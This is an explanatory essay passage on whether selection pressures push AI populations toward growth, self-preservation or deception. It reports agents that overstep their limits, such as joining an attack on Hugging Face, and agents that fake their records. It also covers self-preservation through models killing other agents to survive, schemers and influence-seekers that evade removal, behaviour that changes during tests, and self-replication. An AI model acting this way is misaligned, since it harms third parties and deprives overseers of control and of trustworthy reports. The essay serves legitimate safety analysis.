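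This result depends on choosing the right kind of randomness. When Knierim and colleagues changed 1% of bytes at a time and drew the new ones evenly from all possible values, a replicator took about 440 million programs to appear, almost 90 times as many as in the interacting population. The fast searches used what the researchers already knew about the language. Their correction still shows that a replicator's origin and its takeover of the population can have different causes. The first replicator can appear by chance, and selection explains only why there are soon a hundred thousand of them.

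Whether replicators arise still depends heavily on the language the designers choose. BFF has instructions that copy a byte. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump to a different place in the program. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. In both versions, a replicator they added by hand often took over, but none arose from random code in billions of program runs. They suspect that replicators are less likely to arise when the shortest possible one is long.

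This should make us cautious about applying the result to factories. In BFF, a program needs only its partner's 64 bytes to make a copy. Even the shortest way to make a robot includes mining and smelting, so a self-copying factory is extremely unlikely to arise from random changes to machinery. But people may build one on purpose, as Ray did with his ancestor program, and selection could then act on its descendants.

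Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, studied what happens when random programs can also do useful work. They divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. In the basic version, a program that gave the right answers always got to interact with another program, while one that failed had a 30% chance of doing so. A program that gave the right answers still had to copy itself, because the answers guaranteed only the interaction.

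The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve the problems, and the number of solved problems fell. Later, replicators appeared that needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, and their descendants used the remaining bytes for calculation. The number of solved problems then rose. Selection had begun to favour problem-solving, although the researchers hadn't changed the reward.

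In some runs, programs began to behave differently during a test. The researchers had introduced a small penalty for each step a program took to calculate its answer. One memory location held the input number during a test, which was usually not zero, but it always held zero when programs interacted. Some programs used this difference to stop early during tests and save steps, while still running their copying code at other times. They passed the test without cheating, and at 32 bytes they were almost certainly too small to plan a deception. But inspectors who remove bad variants face a similar problem if the machines behave differently during an inspection.

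### Twenty agents in a market

Programs of 32 or 64 bytes are very different from current AI. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on selection among agents that all ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 and the length of the response didn't matter. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they produced.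 (A token is a word or part of a word.)

An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable surviving agents at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's system prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the rewritten prompt and started with 1,000 units. The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran ten neutral trials without payments or bankruptcies, in which the program replaced two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

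| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The early agents didn't last because of the payments. An agent that was right 37% of the time and risked a fine of 500 would lose about 215 units a round on average, and would be bankrupt after about five rounds. It had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other market, an agent that used 309 tokens would lose 209 units a round, so it would last about as long. It could survive only by writing less.

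The prompts changed accordingly. Prompts from the final rounds included "Double-check your calculations" where errors brought fines, and one began "You are a silent calculator" where tokens cost money. All 20 final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs with token charges, but in none of the neutral runs.

Accuracy collapsed in the token market although nobody penalised accuracy or rewarded mistakes. Accuracy and length are correlated traits, meaning that a common cause tends to make them change together. A language model is better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82, and it was similar in the neutral trials, so selection hadn't created it. In the Price equation, a trait that covaries with fitness changes even if it doesn't affect fitness.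 Removing agents that wrote a lot therefore also removed most of those that got the answer right.

The same could happen to B's work for people. Even if the work itself didn't slow a machine's growth, it could disappear if machines that did it also tended to have another trait that did. It could also spread if it was linked to a trait that helped them grow. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a correlation that researchers already knew about, but people running a real market might not know which traits were linked until one of them had changed.

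### Selection or rewriting?

The neutral trials come close to isolating the transmission term, because random replacement gives no prompt a systematic advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise wasn't statistically significant, but it may reflect a mutation bias. When Claude rewrites a prompt, it may tend to add instructions that make the agent work more carefully, so accuracy could rise even without selection.

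This makes the 94% less impressive, because it should be compared with the neutral condition's 67% as well as with the starting 37%. The remaining 27-point gap was statistically significant. The 67% may overstate how much rewriting contributed, because the neutral condition replaced two agents a round, while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average. Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't attribute the greater token use in the market with fines to selection, since 443 tokens wasn't significantly more than the neutral condition's 383.

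The token market provides stronger evidence. It replaced almost exactly as many agents per round as the neutral condition, and any bias in rewriting was towards longer and more accurate answers. Selection had to overcome any such bias to bring accuracy down to 10%.

Selection changed what this population did without any member wanting the result. The agents couldn't have planned it, because they didn't know the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, got no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude rewrote the prompts without any information about the market. An agent with the prompt "respond as quickly as possible" has something like a motive to be quick, but it has no motive to save money or stay in the market, even though its prompt became common because short answers did both.

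The experiment was small, with one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot run before the main experiment. The agents never traded or communicated, and real customers would probably notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. But where nobody checks the answers, low costs could spread in much the same way.

The experiment also didn't select directly for growth. The population stayed at 20, and agents couldn't use their earnings to buy more computing time or make copies of themselves. Profit only helped an agent avoid bankruptcy and reach the top five, from which the researchers' program chose parents. In the token market, the prompts that spread made agents use about half as many tokens as before, so selection favoured agents that consumed less. To test for growth more directly, researchers could let agents spend their earnings on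 copies or computing time and see whether prompts that tell them to expand become more common.

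## What would the individual members want?

Suppose researchers ran the simulated market again, let agents buy copies of themselves, and found after 25 rounds that nearly every surviving agent bought them. We would know what selection had favoured in that market, but not what the agents wanted. An agent would buy copies if its prompt were "buy as many copies as you can" or "never leave money in your account". With the second prompt, the agent would want to empty its account, and would buy copies only because nothing else was for sale.

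### Hunger and descendants

A motive can be very different from the effect that selection favoured. Hunger is common among animals because the ones that ate lived long enough to breed. But hunger makes a fox want food, not offspring, and a fox that can't breed still gets hungry. People can even satisfy a motive while deliberately preventing the effect, as couples do when they have sex using contraception.

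*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on what motivates AI systems, points out that people's motives vary a lot. Some people seek status more than others, and some are more curious or take more risks. Some want children and others don't, even though everyone's ancestors all reproduced. If selection for reproduction reliably produced a wish to reproduce, we would expect that wish to be about as common as hunger.

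A motive can also have a limit even when the selection that favors it has none. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* observes that selection made our ancestors care a lot about getting enough food, but that hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. Similarly, repair robots might each try to keep ten spare pumps on a shelf and stop once they have ten. If sites with these robots lose fewer processors, a scheduling program might send them more robots, each with its own shelf to fill. After five doublings, a site that started with 20 robots has 640 and needs 6,400 spare pumps instead of 200, though each robot still wants only ten. The scheduling program doesn't aim to enlarge the site either, because it only ranks sites by their losses when it assigns robots.

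So Ellen could be right that selection directs a machine population towards growth, even if no machine in it wants growth.

### Signals that stand in for selection

Selection still has to work through something inside the animal or machine. Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology (the study of knowledge as a product of evolution), called these inner mechanisms vicarious selectors. Heylighen gives the example of a bitter berry. An animal that eats whatever it finds will sooner or later eat something poisonous and die. If bitter things disgust it, it spits the berry out, so its sense of taste does the selecting before natural selection can kill the animal.

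Selectors build on one another. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine the pain will walk around the bush. Heylighen traces the earliest selectors to the cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps poisons out. Disgust and fear are motives in the sense used here, but not every selector is a motive, since a membrane hardly makes choices.

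These stand-ins are sometimes wrong, as when a poisonous fruit is sweet. Heylighen says that natural selection eliminates organisms that systematically make such mistakes, and that over time it has added many selectors to correct the early, crude ones. But selection can correct only for conditions that the ancestors met. A line of robots that evolved where heat always meant a failing pump might keep replacing pumps in a hall that somebody had heated on purpose.

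Heylighen also writes that, at the most basic level, an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. I think his account of selectors instead suggests that the animal cares about bitterness, pain, warmth and many other things, and that caring about them has tended to keep it and its offspring alive. The difference would matter to anyone living alongside evolved machines. We can satisfy a robot that dislikes hot bearings by cooling them, but a robot that wants its own design to spread will still want more copies after we build some.

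### Rewards for water and for opening boxes

It may seem wasteful for selection to rely on stand-ins when it could favour machines that want to multiply. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested a version of this idea on simple learning agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called reward. Singh and colleagues kept this signal separate from fitness, which was their own score for how well the agent's life had gone. They then searched for the best reward function, r*, for a given kind of agent:

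r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and which corners these were varied between environments. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, which added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and thirst returned on average about ten steps after a drink.

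Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The obvious one, which rewards the agent only for not being hungry, did very poorly. The best function gave −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, as well as large positive rewards for having eaten. The extra 0.04 penalty for thirst made agents walk to the water, although water had no direct effect on fitness. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. But agents that found thirst too unpleasant spent so much effort avoiding it that they didn't eat enough.

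The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. To get food, the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did until then could raise its fitness. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant while a box was opening than at other times. Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were still empty. When the food arrived, their fitness began to rise at a nearly constant rate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn where food came from.

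Someone who watched only the first half of such a life would see an agent that liked opening boxes, but couldn't tell from its behaviour that this had anything to do with food.

Singh and colleagues found these functions by scoring every option on a list, so they showed which inner signals would serve fitness best, but not that evolution would find them. Ackley and Littman (1991), whom they cite, did use evolution to shape the signals that simulated creatures learned from. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation with no central scoring. Its agents inherit mutated versions of their parents' reward functions, learn from them during their lives, and die of old age or hunger. This is a better model of an artificial population, because nobody would rank its members either.

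The value of a thirst signal also depends on how limited the agents are. With enough time, the learning method in the first experiment should find the best behaviour for almost any reward, so rewarding only eating should have been enough. A machine that could read in a manual that thirst prevents eating would have even less need to dislike thirst. As machines get better at planning, selection may depend less on stand-ins, and a direct wish to spread may become more workable.

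### What a copied robot might be after

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to help predict what trained AI systems will want. In this model, the patterns of thought most likely to influence a system in use are those whose effects on its actions in training do most to get them selected. Three kinds of motive are likely to be selected this way.

Imagine a factory that copies the repair robots with the best maintenance records. One robot wants to be copied as an end in itself, which makes it a fitness-seeker in the model's terms. Another is a schemer. It wants to cover a distant plain with glass pyramids, and it works hard on the pumps because it will never get near the plain unless it is copied. A third robot has a kludge, which is the model's term for a collection of habits such as replacing any pump that runs hot and wording reports the way inspectors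 like. This robot never thinks about copies or pyramids, but its habits produce an excellent record.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that systems like these can behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. The robots would respond differently to some unusual offers, provided they believed them. If the factory promised a thousand copies to any robot that let its pumps burn out, the fitness-seeker would accept, and the schemer probably would too, since a thousand robots could build more pyramids. The robot with the habits would keep replacing pumps. If the factory then offered to build all the pyramids in return for ending a robot's line, the schemer would accept and the fitness-seeker would refuse.

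*Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses what might favour each motive. A single goal that applies in every situation may be reinforced more often than a habit that applies in only a few, which favours the fitness-seeker and the schemer. But the schemer also has to remember why it is cooperating and check whether cooperation still serves its goal. If cooperation always serves that goal during training, the check never changes what the schemer does and may gradually disappear. The robot would then forget the pyramids and want only to be copied, much as a miser who once wanted money for what it could buy comes to want the money itself.

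Habits should do better than general goals where the work hardly varies. A robot that only meets one kind of pump gains little from a general goal, since a few good rules are enough. A robot that relies on habits is also less likely to take an opportunity unlike anything it met in training, because none of its habits applies.

Redwood Research also distinguishes fitness-seekers that want a high score on the current task from influence-seekers, which want to be the system that people keep and use, even if this means getting less reward. If a developer offers a high score for obvious misbehaviour, a system that wants the score misbehaves and reveals its motive, while an influence-seeker declines because it expects people to remove systems that accept. Developers who keep removing the score-seekers they notice could therefore be left with influence-seekers.

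Influence-seeking is the closest of these motives to a wish for maintenance and increase. But Redwood Research expects an influence-seeker to care mainly about the period over which selection acts on it, such as the current deployment, and wanting influence for a few months is a much smaller aim than wanting to multiply forever. The influence-seeker's willingness to try unusual ways of staying in use could also fade during training, for the same reason that the schemer's check could.

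The argument doesn't show that fitness-seekers will appear, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that they will. A system that wants to do its job as people intended can also come close to the best possible record. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says the model's most important omission is what happens when a system reflects on its own goals, which might matter more than selection. The essay adds that culture explains much of what people want, and predicts the same for AI systems once they can stay coherent long enough to develop something like a culture.

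Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that selfish, unambitious motives could develop into coordinated, long-term ones after deployment, as copies of a system share information. *Fitness-Seekers* gives one reason this could happen. A system with a goal such as "maximise the current reward" has little reason to preserve that goal for the future, so if it also has a slight long-term goal, it may favour the long-term one on reflection. This seems plausible to me, though it is a prediction about how future systems would reason, and people also persuade themselves to give up long-term goals.

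### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model of creatures competing for food. Agents lived on a 30 by 30 grid. They used two units of energy to move, one to stand still and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 from each food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules and the available actions, but no goal of surviving or reproducing.

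With plenty of food, the number of agents running on GPT-4o-mini grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they reached the threshold of 150 units of energy. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. But an agent had only six main actions to choose from (four moves, standing still and reproducing). One that chose at random would reproduce about once every six steps when it had enough energy, so it would also reproduce near the threshold. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk, but report no such comparison for reproduction.

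In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent could kill the other and take its energy, or give away some of its own. A second version of the test added one sentence to the prompt, saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, an agent was told to fetch treasure from the north and warned that it would have to cross a poison zone and would die soon after stepping on it.

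| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When the path was safe, GPT-4o-mini fetched the treasure in half of its trials, and every other model fetched it in all of them. So the warning made a large difference to some models.

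A single survival drive doesn't easily explain these numbers. GPT-4o usually killed to stay alive and usually avoided the poison, as we would expect if it put survival first. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly avoided the poison, yet under the standard prompt it gave energy away in 83% of trials, which shortened its life. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

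The samples also seem very small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each figure. If so, the extra sentence reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six. Even if the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that people write a great deal about staying alive, and models absorb these patterns when they learn to predict text. Their prompt made such text especially likely, because it described agents as able to "die" and to "attack and kill", and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings. Milder wording for the attack produced similar tendencies in early trials, however. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim a message that could easily be a line from a film: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

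The "game" sentence fits the same explanation, because it suggests a different kind of story. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response as a sign that its aggression under the standard prompt came from a real survival instinct, since an agent in a game has nothing to lose. Both explanations fit GPT-4o, but neither accounts for why Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't change.

The agent may also have avoided the poison because it was trying to do the task. If it expected the poison to kill it before it reached the treasure, it had a reason to look for another route or wait, like the robot that avoids trucks on its way to fetch coffee. People also don't usually want somebody they send on an errand to die on the way, and a helpful assistant might assume the same about its instruction. To separate these explanations from a survival drive, researchers could tell the agent that it would certainly reach the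 treasure before it died and that the person who sent it accepted its death.

### Hundreds of agents and an imagined examiner

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. To pass, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Roughly 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

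Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) gives this as the most common reason for joining. Other reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks and to obtain shared infrastructure or login details.

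As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of this kind, so the flags alone would have been enough. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that wasn't running. They were acting on their own picture of how people would score them, and by then more effort couldn't raise their scores. Training had presumably favoured whatever led to high scores, but the agents pursued something that only usually goes with a high score, much as an animal pursues sweetness.

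Some agents also took risks that fit badly with a drive to keep going. They ran experiments that could crash their own run or make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their working budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One recruiter told its target that there would be "NO scoring value loss", since the target had already seen its flag and expected to fail anyway. An agent that put its own continuation first should have refused, and one that wanted only its own score had little reason to volunteer, though it had nothing to lose if it expected to fail.

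However, the agents did gather resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. They acquired login details, computing power outside their own environment and administrator access to a system they shared. Greenblatt's list of reasons includes access and infrastructure but not staying in operation.

Wijk and colleagues inferred these motives largely from the working notes that the models wrote before acting. Such notes don't always reveal why a model acts, but the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read them, so they had less reason to make the notes look innocent. The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour. We therefore can't tell whether these agents wanted high scores, wanted to look successful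 or had several cheating habits, since each could lead to the same actions.

### Upkeep, imitation or the task?

Imitation of human writing seems to me the best explanation for the Sugarscape results. It accounts for the dramatic messages, and it is consistent with one model being ruthless in one scene and self-sacrificing in another. A general drive for upkeep could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro killed, but not why it went into the poison, unless an explicit instruction outweighed the drive. In that case, the drive would rarely matter in a system that spends its time following instructions.

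The July incident makes more sense if the agents were pursuing the task, or a passing score. They looked for resources when these might help them pass, and gave up their own runs when that seemed more useful. Imitation may still explain part of their behavior. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and people write about loyalty to a team at least as often as about survival. Training might also have taught the agents to cooperate, if it ever rewarded several of them for a joint result.

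Neither case shows a wish to grow for its own sake. This is weak evidence about machines that maintain and produce themselves, because none of these agents descended from many generations of machines that had competed to persist. Imitated or task-driven behaviour can also be harmful, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems was harmful whether or not any of the intruders wanted to survive.

The message board grew without any sign that growth was the aim. It began with one agent that needed help with an impossible task, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined. Agents passed working methods to one another, and a technique for falsifying the record of their own actions appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. Messages that brought in new helpers would tend to lead to more messages, so a kind of selection among messages could have started, although Wijk and colleagues didn't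 test for this. An agent that wanted only to understand the scorer could help the board grow by answering a newcomer's question.

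## Are real AI systems selected for their own growth or for usefulness?

Companies decide which AI models to run and on how many machines, although OpenAI didn't decide how many agents joined the message board. Companies put a popular model on more servers, build the next one from similar code and data, and withdraw models that customers stop using. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection may come to dominate this process, and that the most influential AI systems will then be selfish.

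Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because armies, companies and individuals want them for different jobs. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and training data, even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems will spread further because they sell better or because rivals imitate them. Web browsers have evolved this way. Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer and later built a browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product.

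Hendrycks expects selfishness to come from competition. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival only tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. If this makes more money, other companies will copy it. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they drop the checks to save money. Later they give it vague instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business. Once AIs design the next AIs, people have even less influence, and Hendrycks thinks several generations could pass in minutes.

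The looser rule helps an agent only if breaking the law is profitable. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers could make the law-abiding agent more profitable. Hendrycks allows for this, since his rule-breaker risks getting caught only when the fines don't exceed the profits. So how much selfishness competition favours depends on how well courts, customers and auditors detect it. Hendrycks also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

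### What Hendrycks means by "selfish"

Behaviour is selfish in Hendrycks's sense if it helps the agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. This gets the fluke into its next host, though the fluke intends nothing. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody without a job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, even counts AIs as selfish if they help people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

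A tractor that sells well and puts farmhands out of work would arguably count as selfish too. A definition this broad makes it easy to agree that markets favour selfish machines, but we learn little about how those machines will treat us. Hendrycks goes further and says that selfish agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This claim about motives doesn't follow from the definition, because an agent could want only to help its users and still count as selfish because it displaced workers.

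His more specific prediction, that successful AIs will deceive people and seek power, doesn't depend on the word. His list of traits that could help many kinds of AI spread starts with being useful to users, followed by merely appearing useful. Either trait can persuade people to adopt a product, and which one spreads further depends on how well people can tell real usefulness from the appearance of it.

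### Domesticated and feral

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They accept that AI systems can evolve by selection but argue that the outcome depends on what the selection favours and who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people breed it for traits they want, and feral if it reproduces without human supervision.

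Boudry and Friederich think today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. Companies, regulators and customers all want systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative, which can make the systems annoyingly cautious and flattering. The people doing the selecting can also plan ahead, which natural selection can't. Human Progress makes the same case, noting that people decided which GPT models to develop and release, and that GPT-4 didn't spawn GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

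For a domesticated population, usefulness and growth go together. There are so many cows because people want milk and beef. We can tell which of the two selection favours only by looking at what happens when a population stops being useful. If people stopped wanting milk and beef, farmers would breed fewer cows, whereas rats multiply even though people don't want them. By this test, current commercial models are like cows, because a company can stop running a model that nobody wants to use.

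Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they escaped human control and competed without supervision. They disagree with him about whether competition between AI companies resembles that situation.

### Can people control what they breed?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral. They think some current methods are bringing AI closer to going feral, but they don't claim that it already has.

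One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a coding agent and then tests the new version. Agents that do well produce more new versions. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. So people still determine which agents reproduce, as a corn breeder does with plants.

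Müller and his co-authors also think that farm animals are a misleading comparison for AI. Breeders selected for traits such as the taste of milk and the colour of fur, which don't help an animal escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutions behind the paper, people will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, and this may erode their control over it. Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for skill, and that these computers are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster.

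But a chess computer's skill applies only to chess, while a coding agent's skill applies to the kinds of systems that run it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could copy a language model to other computers without human help. The success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6. Customers presumably wanted better programmers, and this ability came with the programming skill, much as accuracy went with longer answers in the simulated market. The result supports what Müller and his co-authors say about the side effects of breeding for capability. It doesn't show that the models are inclined to copy themselves, because the researchers were testing whether they could.

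Another dispute is whether selection by many separate people still resembles domestic breeding. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone can copy and modify them. A platform may then select for engagement, and an attacker for skill at attacking. Müller and his co-authors say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central plan either, and that many breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. An AI that criminals breed for attacks may do great harm, but it still serves the criminals' purposes.

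Boudry is right that someone who breeds machines for malicious ends is still a breeder. But people's choices keep a population of machines diverse only if people want different things. If most platforms drop any system that fails to hold people's attention, their separate choices can produce a population of attention-seeking machines even if nobody wants one.

They also disagree about whether people can breed safely without understanding what they breed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a dangerous dog can bite only the people near it, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model that all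 have the same flaw.

### What if some systems escaped?

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts his opponents' warning that trying to remove them would favour those best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry doesn't expect feral AIs to cause a disaster. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet in decades of conflict with antivirus software, none has taken over every computer. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry expects people to use domesticated AIs to hunt the feral ones. He thinks the feral ones could win permanently only if they improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

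A reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Their ancestors' domestication limits what they can become, and the same might be true of AI. But dogs change slowly, whereas Harris points out that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with them after a single generation. In that case, inherited docility might not last long.

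### What would count as evidence?

Boudry says that deception would be truly Darwinian only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, passed their deceptiveness on, and benefited from it in the environment where selection takes place. He thinks current models meet none of these conditions, and that their apparent deception is mostly imitation of human writing. He argues that once a company has deployed a model, the model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

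Selecting AI systems for usefulness could still favor deception. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. If raters reward a misleading answer during training, the parameter changes that produced it are more likely to last. And if customers prefer a model that hides its mistakes, the company has a reason to build the next one the same way. Boudry would reply that companies retrain models when they notice deception, which makes deceptive models less likely to last, but how much less likely depends on how often companies notice.

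Müller and colleagues don't think regulators should wait for the kind of evidence Boudry describes. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They concede that this ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but find it alarming because a system that can copy itself with heritable changes could begin to evolve outside human control. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

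Boudry objects that precaution also harms people. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more air pollution from fossil fuels and tens of thousands of early deaths. But he supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they disagree less about policy than about how close the danger is.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to measure that distance. They would check an AI system for five properties:

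- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
- Rewards, markets, user engagement or the need to avoid removal favour some versions over others.
- The system can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser, cloud servers or robots.

The five properties would help an inspector recognise a population that can evolve, but a domesticated population could have all of them. To tell whether a population had gone feral, the inspector would also need to know who could stop the copying and whether versions that people no longer wanted would disappear.

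### When AIs design their successors

Harris's model falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because AIs design their own successors while people decide which ones to run. People control a program's fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to its descendants, but they can't control which successors it proposes. Harris represents the possible programs as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program.

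A program that does its job brilliantly may design poor successors, so its own fitness doesn't tell us how its descendants will do. For this, Harris uses the lineage exponent. Suppose we start with one unit of program n, and after s generations it has Zₙ(s) units of descendants. The lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A program's exponent is the average factor by which its lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. For example, suppose program X has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Its lineage triples once and then stays the same size, so its exponent is 1. Program Y has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, so its exponent is 1.1. If the two start equally common, Y's lineage is larger from the thirteenth generation onwards.

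In this model, fitness doesn't have to rise over time. If every program designs just one successor, slightly worse than itself, selection has nothing to act on and fitness can fall to zero. Fisher's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes offspring match their parents. Harris admits it seems odd for an intelligent program to design worse successors, but says a temporary drop in fitness might be necessary for later success.

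Harris shows that fitness will approach its maximum if two conditions hold. First, there must be an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach. Second, every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. He calls the second condition η-locking.

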